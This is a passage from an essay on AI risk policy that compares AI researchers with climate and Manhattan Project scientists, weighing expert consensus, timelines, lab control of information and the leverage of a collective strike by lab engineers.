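Glavovic's case for a moratorium depends on the science being settled, and AI researchers are nowhere near that kind of agreement. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent, but individual answers varied widely. Climate scientists can measure the temperature, and the St Louis researchers could measure strontium in teeth, but nobody can yet measure the risk from superintelligence in that way. Research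 into how dangerous AI is could therefore still change what governments ought to do.

Agreement about a danger may not produce agreement about policy. Franck and Oppenheimer both knew what the bomb could do, and they gave opposite advice about using it. Climate scientists agree on the causes of warming and still argue about nuclear power. AI researchers who want to wait for a consensus before supporting any policy could wait a very long time.

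AI may also leave much less time than climate change has. The test ban came six years after Pauling began his petition, and climate scientists have been warning governments for decades. If the forecasts of November 2026 are right, the Nunn–Lugar Act is a more useful model. It took weeks, but only because researchers had a report ready, a foundation could get them a meeting, and two senators already wanted to do something. Franck's group started too late. They wrote their report less than two months before Hiroshima, when the officials in charge had already made up their minds.

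The biggest difference between climate science and AI is who employs the experts. Most climate scientists work for universities and governments, and can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission. Frontier labs employ many of the people who best understand the newest AI models, and the labs decide what outsiders may see. In this respect AI is more like the Manhattan Project, where Groves controlled the information and the official route to the president. It also resembles the oil industry's research. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain.

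Working for the labs gives AI researchers a power that climate scientists lack. If a large share of a lab's engineers refused to work, the lab would lose labor it needs, whereas a strike by climate scientists wouldn't stop anyone from burning coal. Nor would a strike by AI policy researchers stop anyone from training a model. The engineers would have to act together, since the Manhattan Project carried on after Rotblat left. They may also have to act soon, because a strike will matter less as AI systems take over more of their work.
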